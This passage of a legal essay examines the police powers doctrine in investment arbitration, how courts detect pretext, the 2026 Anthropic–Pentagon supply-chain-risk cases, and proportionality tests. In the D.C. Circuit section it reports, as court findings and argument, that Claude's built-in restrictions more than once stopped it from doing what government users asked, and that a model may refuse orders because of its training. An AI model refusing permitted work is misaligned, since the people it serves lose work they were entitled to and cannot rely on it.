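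*Philip Morris* is weaker support for the doctrine than it first appears, because the claim would have failed without the doctrine. The same is true of *Chemtura v Canada* (2010), which concerned a ban on the pesticide lindane. The arbitrators found no substantial loss, and also found that the ban was a valid use of police powers. *Saluka* is much better evidence that a state owes no compensation even when the investor loses the whole investment.

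### Exception or defence

Suppose a speed limit does not apply to ambulances. An ambulance driver who exceeds it has broken no rule, and a court needs to know only that the vehicle was an ambulance on duty. An ordinary driver who speeds to hospital with a sick child has broken the rule and asks to be excused, so the court will ask how sick the child was and whether the driver could have called for help.

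The legal scholar Caroline Henckels distinguished exceptions from defences in investment treaties in 2018, as Rammila explains. If the police powers doctrine is an exception, the ban on expropriation does not apply to measures that qualify, so the state has breached nothing. Arbitrators may check whether a measure qualifies, but if it does, they have no authority to consider whether it was fair or too harsh. If the doctrine is a defence, the state has done something that would be unlawful without a justification, and arbitrators can examine that justification closely. A developer whose model a state had banned could then argue that a better filter would have been enough, which arbitrators might never consider if the doctrine were an exception.

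Another scholar, Ben Mostafa, thinks the distinction makes little difference, since a state that succeeds pays nothing either way. He is right about states that succeed, but a state is more likely to fail when the arbitrators examine its case more closely.

Tribunals have not applied the doctrine consistently. Most word it as an exception, but the arbitrators in *Philip Morris* also asked whether the measures were proportionate, which fits a defence better. Pellet would call the measure an expropriation and let its purpose affect only the duty to pay, so the other conditions for a lawful expropriation would still apply.

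The disagreement matters even when a treaty contains an express exception. In *Eco Oro v Colombia* (2021), a Canadian mining company relied on a trade agreement that exempted measures to protect the environment. The arbitrators found that Colombia had validly used its police powers but had failed to treat the company fairly. Henckels objected that a measure covered by an exception does not breach the treaty, so compensation should not arise. Rammila finds this persuasive where the treaty contains such an exception, but not where arbitrators have to supply one themselves.

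### Whether the doctrine is customary law

Customary international law consists of rules that states generally follow because they believe they are legally bound to. Its content matters here because about 85% of the investment treaties in force are older ones that do not necessarily mention police powers. The expropriation article in the treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay did not mention them, so the arbitrators in *Philip Morris* applied the doctrine through the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires arbitrators to take account of other rules of international law that bind the parties. If the doctrine is not customary law, arbitrators cannot use the Convention to apply it in this way.

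To show that customary law recognises the police powers doctrine, the arbitrators cited a draft convention that Harvard scholars wrote in 1961, the American summary of 1987, an OECD paper, a series of arbitral decisions since 2000, and clauses in recent treaties. Mitchell (2017) reaches the same conclusion in *The ‘Right to Regulate’ in the Public Interest and the ‘Police Power’*, a historical study that goes back to diplomatic correspondence from before 1945.

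The older cases are not very good evidence for the doctrine. Pellet, who accepts that it is now firmly established, examines three that lawyers often cite. In *Poggioli* (1903), Venezuela owed nothing for closing a port because the claimants had no contract with the government. In *Parsons* (1926), the property was destroyed in wartime. In *Kügele* (1932), the claimant could have paid the disputed tax and stayed in business.

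The recent treaties can support either side. Ranjan and Anand argue that states would not write the doctrine into treaties if they were sure it was already law. The arbitrators in *Philip Morris* thought the clauses reflected existing law, even if states had added them only as a precaution. It is hard to choose between these readings without knowing what the negotiators believed. Rammila adds that even a customary rule would give way to a treaty that specifically promises compensation for measures equivalent to expropriation.

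The clauses suggest that the doctrine has a limit. The trade agreement between Canada and the European Union, which the arbitrators cited, exempts non-discriminatory measures that protect public welfare, except in rare cases where their impact is so severe given their purpose that it "appears manifestly excessive". The American model treaty also makes an exception for "rare circumstances". There is good evidence that states need not pay for the ordinary costs of health and safety rules, but much weaker evidence that they may completely destroy an investment without paying.

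### The loophole objection

*Magyar Farming v Hungary* (2019) concerned a British-owned farming business that lost its lease of state land after Hungary changed the rules for such leases. The arbitrators repeated the warning from *Pope & Talbot* about a "gaping loophole" and noted that investment treaties require compensation for indirect expropriation even if the measure serves a public purpose, does not discriminate and follows due process.

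Those conditions are nearly the same as the ones that exempt a measure under *Methanex*. Ranjan and Anand argue that if a measure that meets them is not an expropriation, the promise to compensate investors for indirect expropriation covers very little. Bonnitcha replies to Schreuer that a state must still pay for a factory it seizes. This does not fully answer Ranjan and Anand's objection, because the treaties also promise compensation for indirect expropriation.

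The doctrine also makes the owner bear the loss, which answers Higgins's question of who should pay but can be unfair when a neutral rule falls on one company. Pellet suggests borrowing from French law, under which citizens share public burdens equally. In 1934 France banned cream substitutes to protect its dairy farmers. La Fleurette made one that posed no danger to health, and had to stop. In 1938 the highest French administrative court ordered the state to compensate the company, because a burden created for the general good should fall on everyone. The case for paying La Fleurette was strong because its product had hurt nobody. Onur Bulut's narrower version of the police powers doctrine adds a test of proportionality to reduce the unfairness.

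Supporters of the doctrine reply that elected governments should make these choices. In *S.D. Myers v Canada* (2000), which Born quotes, the arbitrators observed that governments misjudge facts and adopt policies that don't work, and that the usual remedy is domestic politics and law, "including elections". Foreign investors can't vote, although a large one may have more influence than most voters. The argument is stronger for a law that a parliament has debated than for an order that officials issue overnight. It does not apply to a developer's own restrictions, because an AI company's customers did not elect its managers.

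A second reply is that arbitrators lack the necessary expertise. In *Chemtura* the tribunal declined to "second-guess the correctness of the science-based decision-making" of Canada's pesticide regulator. Three lawyers appointed for a single case are poorly qualified to judge whether a pesticide is toxic, or whether a model could help an amateur make a virus. But this only supports leaving the question of danger to the regulator, which may have no special knowledge of who should bear the cost of removing a dangerous product.

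The third reply is Nikièma's fear that the prospect of claims will stop governments from regulating. The arbitrators in *Feldman v Mexico* (2002) wrote that reasonable regulation "cannot be achieved if any business that is adversely affected may seek compensation". Uruguay told the tribunal in *Philip Morris* that Ecuador and other countries had considered allowing only one version of each cigarette brand, but that the case had deterred them. Born found no independent evidence of this and thought states were unlikely to give up important health measures because someone might sue.

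The police powers doctrine doesn't stop an investor from bringing a claim, so even a state that expects to win has some reason to hesitate. Uruguay took more than six years to defeat all of the Philip Morris companies' claims. According to *Philip Morris Brands Sàrl, Philip Morris Products S.A. and Abal Hermanos S.A* (2017), a note in the *World Trade Review*, the arbitrators ordered the companies to pay 70% of Uruguay's legal costs, and Uruguay had to pay the rest.

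## How courts test whether a stated purpose is the real one

The police powers doctrine protects only measures that a government adopts in good faith. Anyone applying it therefore needs a way to detect pretext, a stated purpose that hides the real one.

A pretext is a false account of one's reasons, which is different from a mistake about the facts. Suppose an official bans an AI model because she mistakenly believes it can design viruses. A court may cancel the ban for lack of evidence, but she has told the truth about her reasons. If she bans the model to help a rival company but says she is worried about viruses, her stated reason is a pretext, even if the model later turns out to be dangerous.

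### What counts as evidence

Officials rarely admit to a hidden motive, so judges infer it from other facts. American courts usually begin with the list of factors in *Village of Arlington Heights v Metropolitan Housing Development Corporation* (1977). In 1971 a non-profit developer asked a suburb of Chicago to rezone 15 acres for 190 low- and moderate-income homes. The village refused. Only 27 of its roughly 64,000 residents were black, and the developer argued that officials wanted to keep black families out.

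The Supreme Court held that the village's refusal to allow the apartments did not violate the Constitution merely because it hurt one racial group more than others. The developer had to prove a discriminatory purpose. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that judges could consider how heavily the decision fell on one group, the events leading up to it, any departure from the usual procedure or criteria, and what officials said and wrote at the time. He added that the case would have been far different if the village had always allowed apartments on the land and changed the rule when it heard of the project. But the village had zoned the land for single-family houses since 1959 and had followed its normal procedure, so the developer lost its constitutional claim.

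In *Department of Commerce v New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court did not accept the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the 2020 census. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Internal documents showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and that his staff had gone from department to department looking for one that would request it. After the Justice Department made the request, it declined to discuss other ways of getting the data. Chief Justice John Roberts concluded that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived", and the Court sent the decision back to the Commerce Department.

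Roberts also held that the Constitution allowed a citizenship question and that the evidence before Ross could have justified one. It was enough for the Court that the reason Ross gave did not explain what he had done, and it never established what he really wanted.

In *ADC v Hungary* (2006), the arbitrators expected the state to prove its purpose. Two Cypriot companies had helped renovate one terminal at Budapest airport and build another, in return for a part in running them. A ministerial decree ended their role at the start of 2002. Hungary said it had acted to bring its law into line with European Union rules and to protect its strategic interests. It could not show how European law required the change, and it never explained what those interests were. In 2005 it sold most of the airport's operating company to a British firm, and the arbitrators thought the sale left little to debate.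 They awarded the investors $76.2 million.

All of this evidence can have an innocent explanation. An official who learns that a model helps people build weapons may skip the usual hearings and overlook a milder option because there is no time. Haste is more suspicious when officials have known the facts for months.

### How the Pentagon came to designate Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The contract terms for Claude Gov, the version for national security work, permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They banned only a few uses, including mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026)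 describes these terms as purely contractual. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them on Pentagon systems and cannot see what the military asks Claude to do.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

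On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he threatened either to designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers who might sabotage government systems, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do business with the company. Formal letters followed in early March. Hegseth had used two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in separate courts.

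### Judge Lin's rulings

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco suspended all three measures: the President's ban, the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and the designation under the older of the two laws. At that stage Anthropic only had to show that it would probably win. Lin found that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. If the Pentagon was worried about control of its operations, she wrote, it could just stop using Claude. At the hearing, the government's lawyer had conceded that Hegseth's order to contractors had "absolutely no legal effect at all" and had been unable to say why Hegseth issued it.

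In her final ruling on 27 August, issued after the government had handed over its internal records, she used nearly every kind of evidence on Powell's list. The two usage bans were already in force when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and an agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon identified no supply chain risk until 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced one. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract that "we are very close here".

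The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum that Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote after the announcements. The government conceded that it had made procedural errors. Its records did not show which less intrusive measures it had considered, although the law allows a designation only if none is reasonably available.

Officials had also criticised Anthropic in public. Hegseth accused it of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal", and the President called it a "radical left, woke company". Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for distrusting it. An early analysis in Lawfare had predicted that Hegseth's statements might doom the government's case. *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert, 2026) criticises officials both for flimsy security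 allegations and for attacking businesses on social media. The posts made Lin's task easier. Proving pretext from what people say has a general weakness, because an official who had the same motive but said less in public would have left much less evidence.

The measures were poorly suited to their stated aim. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. But the government did not dispute Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access a model after delivering it, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Hegseth had also threatened to force Anthropic to supply a product he later called a threat. In April, officials were discussing how agencies could use the company's new Mythos model.

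Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She held that the government had punished it for criticism, had denied it a hearing beforehand, and had misused the law on supply chain risks. She also said that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief for the government in the other case, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason not to buy Claude, but a much weaker reason to stop a defence contractor from using it for unrelated work.

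### The D.C. Circuit's decision

The second designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April three judges refused to suspend it while they considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them comparing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with judicial management of military procurement during an active conflict.

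In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, in a majority opinion joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a risk. Anthropic builds restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed.

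Katsas rejected the claim of retaliation. He concluded that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential, not because it supported more regulation of AI. He also found that the Pentagon had promptly notified the company and given it a fair chance to respond. The majority wrote that it was up to the President and the Secretary of War to decide how to balance the risks of AI in war (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

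Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the Act's definition of a supply chain risk. At the May hearing, she had said she saw no evidence of maliciousness by Anthropic and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

Both cases may continue. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government had already appealed against Lin's March injunction, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against her August ruling too.

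### Why the two courts disagreed

Lin and the D.C. Circuit reviewed different measures under different laws, so their decisions don't necessarily show that Lin used a strict test of purpose and the D.C. Circuit a lenient one.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Measures under review | The President's ban, the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and one designation | The other designation only |
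| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it, but Lin held that the Constitution did | The statute requires it beforehand, except in urgent cases |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

The first difference, the scope of the measures, matters a great deal. The President's ban covered every federal agency, including those with no military role, and Hegseth's order covered contractors' private business. These measures fitted a security purpose worst, and the D.C. Circuit did not have to justify them. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude. But she struck down a designation that kept Anthropic out of military systems, much like the one the D.C. Circuit upheld, so scope can't be the whole explanation.

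The wording of the laws explains some of the rest. One refers to "an adversary" who may "subvert" a system, which is hard to apply to an American company that argues openly about a contract. The 2018 law refers to "any person" who may "manipulate" one, which is easier to satisfy. But "manipulate" appears in a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, so a reader could reasonably think the law still requires bad intent. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic complains that officials can now exclude any contractor "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive".

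Both laws require a finding that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", so that requirement does not explain the different results. The wording of the laws also does not explain why the judges disagreed about free speech, because the First Amendment applies equally to both designations.

The judges drew different conclusions from overlapping records. Lin knew that Claude had refused government requests, but she noted that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model in 2025 and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She also discussed the overseas operation. An unnamed Anthropic executive had raised questions with another supplier about Claude's use in it, but Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Katsas treated similar facts as reasons to doubt whether Claude would perform.

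The judges were partly considering different dangers. Lin's strongest finding was that Anthropic cannot tamper with a model once the Pentagon has it. That answers the fear of sabotage well, but a model that nobody can alter may still refuse an order because of its training. Testing would reveal some of those refusals, but Katsas suggested at the hearing that tests of the current model were of limited use because the AI the military needs in three months will be totally different. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Her point is true of every large AI model, so it can't by itself justify excluding only Anthropic.

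The records also differed on procedure. The determination under the 2018 law was dated 3 March, but Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it had not received the document until 19 March. The company then asked the Pentagon to reconsider and received a decision by early June. The D.C. Circuit could therefore consider this later exchange. Lin focused on what the government had done before it acted, and found no urgency that could excuse the lack of a hearing.

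The last difference between the judges is how far they deferred to the government. Lin agreed that judges owe the government deference on national security, but thought that officials' words and conduct had undermined their explanation. Katsas and Rao were more reluctant to second-guess the Secretary. They could point to *Trump v Hawaii* (2018), in which the Supreme Court upheld limits on travel from several mostly Muslim countries, despite the President's earlier call to keep all Muslims out. The Court accepted the order because security concerns could plausibly explain it and because officials had first carried out a worldwide review. Tuli (2026), in *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext*, argues that courts must separate genuine security judgments from pretextual ones before they defer. On that view, Lin was right to be suspicious of an assessment that officials wrote only after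 announcing its conclusion.

The choice between judging by burden and judging by purpose explains very little of why the two courts reached different outcomes. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), but neither court decided the case on the size of that loss. On free speech, both asked why the government had acted and gave opposite answers. Much of the difference in outcome came from the scope of the measures and the wording of the laws. The courts disagreed about motive because the judges read the evidence differently and trusted the Secretary to different degrees.

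### Mixed motives

Powell noted in *Arlington Heights* that public bodies rarely act for a single reason. The Court therefore requires the challenger to show first that the improper purpose was one motivating factor. The government can then defend its decision by proving that it would have made the same one without that purpose.

On the same day, the Court applied this approach to free speech in *Mt. Healthy City School District v Doyle*. A school board had declined to renew a teacher's contract, partly because he had told a radio station about a new dress code for teachers. He had also made obscene gestures at pupils. The Court held that the board could win if it proved that it would have let him go even if he had not contacted the station. Otherwise an employee at risk of losing their job could protect it by criticising the employer just before a decision.

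The answer may differ for different parts of a decision. The Pentagon would probably have stopped buying Claude even if Amodei had never spoken in public, because it insisted on "all lawful uses" in every AI contract. A quiet refusal is much less likely to have led the President to ban Claude from the whole government. Lin's ruling is therefore most persuasive on the broadest measures, and the D.C. Circuit's account is most persuasive on military purchasing.

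The ideal comparison would be between Anthropic and a company that refused the same terms in private, but there was no such company, since Hegseth told Anthropic that his other suppliers had never raised its concerns. The order of events gives both sides some support. Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei publicly refused, and made it depend on the contract, which supports Katsas. But Amodei had already published an essay and given a newspaper interview on the subject, and Michael's memorandum expressly mentions the press, which supports the other side.

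Hegseth may have used the designation to force Anthropic to accept his terms, a third explanation that fits the evidence at least as well. It would explain why he set a deadline and considered compelling the company to supply Claude, and why Michael kept negotiating afterwards. If so, the fear of sabotage was still a pretext, even though the government did not mainly want to punish speech. A finding that the Pentagon acted because of the contract is therefore a better answer to the claim of retaliation than to the charge of pretext. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports a related argument from the company's petition, that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

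The test in *Department of Commerce* is more lenient about unstated motives. Roberts wrote that a court may not reject an official's stated reason merely because the official also had others, including political ones. A minister who restricts a dangerous model would pass that test even if she is also pleased to hurt a company she dislikes, provided she really thinks the model is dangerous. She could still lose a retaliation claim if she would not have restricted the model without the company's criticism.

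### Whose purpose counts

Hegseth signed the designation, so the courts could focus on a few people's motives. Two other officials formally recommended it, but only after he had announced it and declared the decision final, so their recommendation is weak evidence of independent judgment.

A legislature's purpose is harder to assess. Suppose a parliament of 100 members passes a limit on AI training by 51 votes to 49. Thirty of the supporters fear an accident, and 21 want to protect a local company from competition. The bill needed both groups to pass, so one can equally say that the law exists because of protectionism or because of safety.

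The US Supreme Court has been wary of attributing one legislator's motive to the rest of the legislature. In *United States v O'Brien* (1968), it upheld a ban on destroying military draft cards, although some members of Congress had spoken of stopping anti-war protests. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that one legislator's reason for making a speech about a law may not be the reason many others voted for it. In *Brnovich v Democratic National Committee* (2021), the Court refused to attribute a sponsor's motives to the whole Arizona legislature, because members who vote for a bill are not its sponsor's agents.

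Judges can find a common purpose among lawmakers when the evidence for it is widespread. In *Hunter v Underwood* (1985), the US Supreme Court struck down a rule in Alabama's 1901 constitution that took the vote from people convicted of certain offences. The delegates who wrote that constitution had openly set out to establish white supremacy, so the Court did not have to guess what a silent majority thought. Without such evidence, checking whether a law's text fits its stated aim is usually more reliable than counting lawmakers' motives.

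The law on pretext concerns officials, so it applies to a company's restrictions only by analogy. A company's purpose is in one respect easier to assess than a parliament's, because a chief executive can often decide alone. But employees may support the same restriction for different reasons. A safety team might want to hold a model back because it is dangerous, while the finance team welcomes the delay because the company is short of computing power.

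Hegseth in effect accused Anthropic of pretext as well, writing that its "true objective" was to seize a veto over military operations. The timing counts against this, since both usage bans had been in the Pentagon's terms from the beginning. Anthropic also gave up most of its other restrictions and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which a company seeking control over operations would be unlikely to do. Hegseth's best evidence is Michael's account of a meeting in December 2025. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception, which an officer in the middle of an operation might reasonably call a veto.

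Anthropic also had mixed motives, though it stated both. Amodei said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that some uses of AI undermine democratic values. If the models became reliable enough, only the second reason would remain, so a later decision to keep or drop the ban on surveillance would be better evidence of what the company cared about than anything it said during the negotiations.

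## Tests that weigh purpose and burden in stages

Both laws that Hegseth used against Anthropic required a finding that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Proportionality, a legal test that German judges developed in the nineteenth century to control the police, also includes a search for less intrusive measures. Courts in Canada, South Africa and much of Europe now use versions of it to review many kinds of government decisions. Some arbitrators use it to decide when a state that regulates for a good reason must still compensate the property owner.

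### The four steps of proportionality

In an expropriation claim, the owner first has to prove a serious loss. Without one, Nikièma notes, the arbitrators need not consider proportionality. If the loss is serious, they go through the four steps Rammila sets out, and a measure that fails any of them counts as an expropriation. In a constitutional case, a measure that fails is usually invalid.

The measure must have an aim important enough to justify limiting the owner's rights. The government must show this and can use the text of the measure, records of its deliberations and evidence that the problem exists. Most measures that protect health or safety pass. If a measure fails, the government loses, because there is no legitimate benefit to weigh against the owner's loss. How judges describe the aim also affects the later steps. If they say a ban on a chemical aims to get rid of the chemical,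 no milder rule could achieve that, but if they say it aims to prevent poisoning, a limit on the dose might be enough.

The measure must also be rationally connected to its aim. Scientific studies and experience in other countries are typical evidence. In *R v Oakes* (1986), the Supreme Court of Canada considered a federal law that presumed anyone who possessed an illegal drug intended to sell it. Police had caught David Oakes with eight one-gram vials of hashish oil. The court held that the government had to justify the law. It accepted that stopping drug dealing was important, but struck down the presumption because possessing a small amount of a drug does not suggest that someone is a dealer. Other courts require only that a measure be capable of helping, as the arbitrators did in *Philip Morris*.

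A measure can also fail because it covers too little. In 2009 the British Treasury barred financial firms from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, to hinder Iran's nuclear programme. The UK Supreme Court ruled against the Treasury in 2013 by five votes to four, because other Iranian banks could provide the same services and the Treasury had not justified singling out Bank Mellat. An order against a single AI model would be open to the same criticism if other public models could do the same harm.

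Judges then ask whether a less restrictive measure would have achieved the aim. If so, at least part of the owner's loss was unnecessary. The evidence includes the options that officials considered, what those options would have cost, and the rules in other countries. It would be unfair to make a government disprove every imaginable alternative. In *US – Gambling* (2005), a dispute over American limits on online betting, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body required the complaining country to name an alternative and the United States then to show why it was not good enough.

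An alternative has to be effective as well as mild. Suppose a ban on a chemical prevents 100 poisonings a year and costs the manufacturer $50 million a year, while a warning label would prevent 95 and cost $2 million. The label protects slightly fewer people, so strictly speaking it does not achieve the aim equally well, and the ban passes.

The last stage is the fair balance between benefit and burden. In this example, the judges have to decide whether preventing five more poisonings a year is worth an extra $48 million. Both sides can supply evidence about the size of the harm and the loss, but neither can prove as a fact that one outweighs the other. A government can fail at this stage even if its aim is genuine, its measure works and no alternative is equally good. Under the police powers doctrine, as the arbitrators stated it in *Methanex*, the same government would owe no compensation.

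### Sporrong and Lönnroth v Sweden

Investment arbitrators borrowed proportionality from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears claims that states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. A protocol to the Convention protects the "peaceful enjoyment" of possessions but allows states to control how people use property. The Court's key judgment is *Case of Sporrong and Lönnroth v. Sweden* (1982), which concerned plans to rebuild the centre of Stockholm.

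In 1956 the Swedish government gave Stockholm permission to expropriate 164 properties, including the Sporrong family's, where the city wanted to build a viaduct and a car park. The government kept extending the permit, which lasted 23 years, and a separate ban on new construction lasted 25. Another owner, Mrs Lönnroth, was subject to a similar permit for eight years and a construction ban for twelve. She tried to sell seven times, but the buyers withdrew after consulting the city. By the late 1970s the city wanted fewer cars in the centre, and in 1979 the government cancelled the permits. The city never took either property, and Swedish law gave the owners no compensation for the years of uncertainty.

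The European Court of Human Rights held that Sweden had not expropriated the buildings, because the owners could still use and sell them, and 66 properties with similar permits had been sold. A tribunal that applied the sole effects doctrine would probably have stopped there. The Court also considered whether Sweden had struck "a fair balance" between the community's interests and the owners' rights. It accepted that governments need wide discretion when they plan large cities. But it saw no reason why Swedish law should not provide for reassessing the permits at reasonable intervals, especially as the plans for the sites had changed several times. When Mrs Lönnroth asked the government to withdraw her permit, it replied that it could not do so without the city's consent. The Court found that Sweden had violated both owners' right to property.

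The Court objected to the lack of any review, not to the redevelopment. By the same reasoning, an access limit on an AI model is easier to defend if officials have to reconsider it every six months than if it has no end date.

Bonnitcha explains that Strasbourg judges count any payment to the owner as part of the balance, so some compensation can make a harsh measure fair. Investment arbitrators consider payment only after they have found an expropriation. When they borrow the Strasbourg test, a small difference in the balance can therefore determine whether the owner receives full compensation or none.

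### Tecmed v Mexico

The Spanish company Tecmed owned a hazardous-waste landfill near Hermosillo, a Mexican city of almost a million people. In November 1998 the federal environmental agency refused to renew its permit. The ICSID arbitrators in *Tecmed v Mexico* (2003) held that the refusal had destroyed the investment's entire value, because the site could never again operate as a landfill and nobody would buy land that held ten years' worth of hazardous waste.

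The arbitrators quoted *Santa Elena* in refusing to exempt a regulation merely because it benefits society. But they required "a reasonable relationship of proportionality" between the investor's burden and the state's aim, rather than deciding the case on the loss alone. They said they would start from deference to the state but also consider that foreign investors cannot vote and have little say in the decisions that affect them.

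Mexico said it had acted to protect health and the environment and to respond to public opposition. But its own officials had repeatedly found that the landfill posed no health risk. When Tecmed's local subsidiary broke the permit's conditions, officials had only fined it, and they wanted the same company to run a larger landfill elsewhere. The arbitrators concluded that the agency had acted mainly because residents objected to a waste dump so close to the city. They then decided that this opposition did not amount to a serious emergency, partly because the two demonstrations had drawn only 200 and 400 people.

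Mexico also had a milder option, because the company had agreed to move, and to pay much of the cost, once the authorities found a new site. If officials feared that the company would stall, they could have renewed the permit but refused permission for extra storage. The arbitrators ordered Mexico to pay about $5.5 million.

The best reason for that result is that a milder option was available. The number of demonstrators is a much less convincing reason. Opponents had blocked the landfill for more than a month and held a sit-in at the town hall for 192 days. A government should also be able to respond to its residents before there is a crisis. A mayor who had won an election by promising to move the landfill would have struggled to meet the arbitrators' standard.

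The tribunals in *Azurix v Argentina* and *LG&E v Argentina* later endorsed the *Tecmed* approach. According to Nikièma, neither had a chance to apply it, because the investors had not lost enough.

### Penn Central and the model treaties

American judges use staged tests, called strict and intermediate scrutiny, for laws that restrict speech. For most regulatory takings they use a looser method from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v New York City* (1978). New York had made Grand Central Terminal a protected landmark and then refused to let its owner build an office tower of more than fifty storeys on top. The Supreme Court found no taking. It said it had no "set formula" for such cases, but it listed factors that mattered: the economic impact on the owner, the interference with investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action.

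Economic impact usually means the fall in market value. Bonnitcha found in 2008 that owners seldom won if they had lost less than 85%, and that even a loss above 90% did not guarantee success. Expectations count if the owner has put money into a particular use. Penn Central could go on running the station as before, which proved decisive against its claim. Judges assess the character of the action by asking whether the government has singled out one owner, and whether it is preventing a harm or obtaining a public benefit. They give economic impact the most weight but have said little about how to combine the factors.

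Judges who apply *Penn Central* do not ask whether the measure works. *Lingle v Chevron* (2005) concerned Hawaii's cap on the rent that oil companies could charge dealers who leased their petrol stations. Hawaii meant the cap to keep petrol prices down, and Chevron argued that it would not. The Supreme Court held that this was irrelevant to whether the cap was a taking, because a law's effectiveness does not show how heavy its burden is or who bears it. An owner who loses 80% of a property's value to a useless rule would therefore probably fail under *Penn Central* but have a good chance under proportionality. The owner could still challenge the rule under the Constitution's due process guarantee.

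One small part of American takings law does proceed in stages. In *Dolan v City of Tigard* (1994), a city in Oregon would let Florence Dolan enlarge her shop only if she gave up land for flood control and a cycle path. The Supreme Court required the city to show first that its demands were connected to the harm the bigger shop would cause, and then that they were roughly proportional to that harm. The city had not shown that the extra traffic justified the path. An AI developer that had to give the government a copy of its model to obtain a licence might make a similar argument, but the Court has so far used this test only for permits to build on or develop land.

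The *Penn Central* factors entered investment treaties because Congress instructed American negotiators in 2002 to seek rules on expropriation that matched American law. In 2004 the United States and Canada each published a model treaty, a template for future negotiations, with the same three factors in almost identical words. Both models say that a fall in value does not by itself prove an indirect expropriation, and that, except in "rare circumstances", non-discriminatory measures to protect public welfare are not expropriations. The Canadian model gives an example of such circumstances, a measure so severe in light of its purpose that nobody could reasonably believe officials had adopted it in good faith, which makes an excessive burden evidence of pretext.

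Nikièma reads these clauses as a presumption in the state's favour, not a full exemption. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations' 2009 investment agreement protects states more. It has no exception for rare circumstances, and arbitrators consider the government's binding written commitments instead of the investor's expectations. But they must also consider whether a measure is "disproportionate to the public purpose", which seems pointless if every non-discriminatory measure for public welfare is exempt.

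### Bulut's narrower police powers test

Rammila recommends Bulut's (2022) narrower, "mitigated" version of the police powers doctrine for cases where owners lose everything even though a milder measure would have worked.

Bulut keeps the *Methanex* conditions on good faith, discrimination and earlier promises, and adds others. The state must act as a regulator, not a purchaser, so it cannot use the measure to acquire the property or obtain goods and services for itself. The measure must protect an essential public interest. Bulut names internal security, public order, public health and the environment, but accepts that no list can be complete. The measure must also pass all four steps of the proportionality test.

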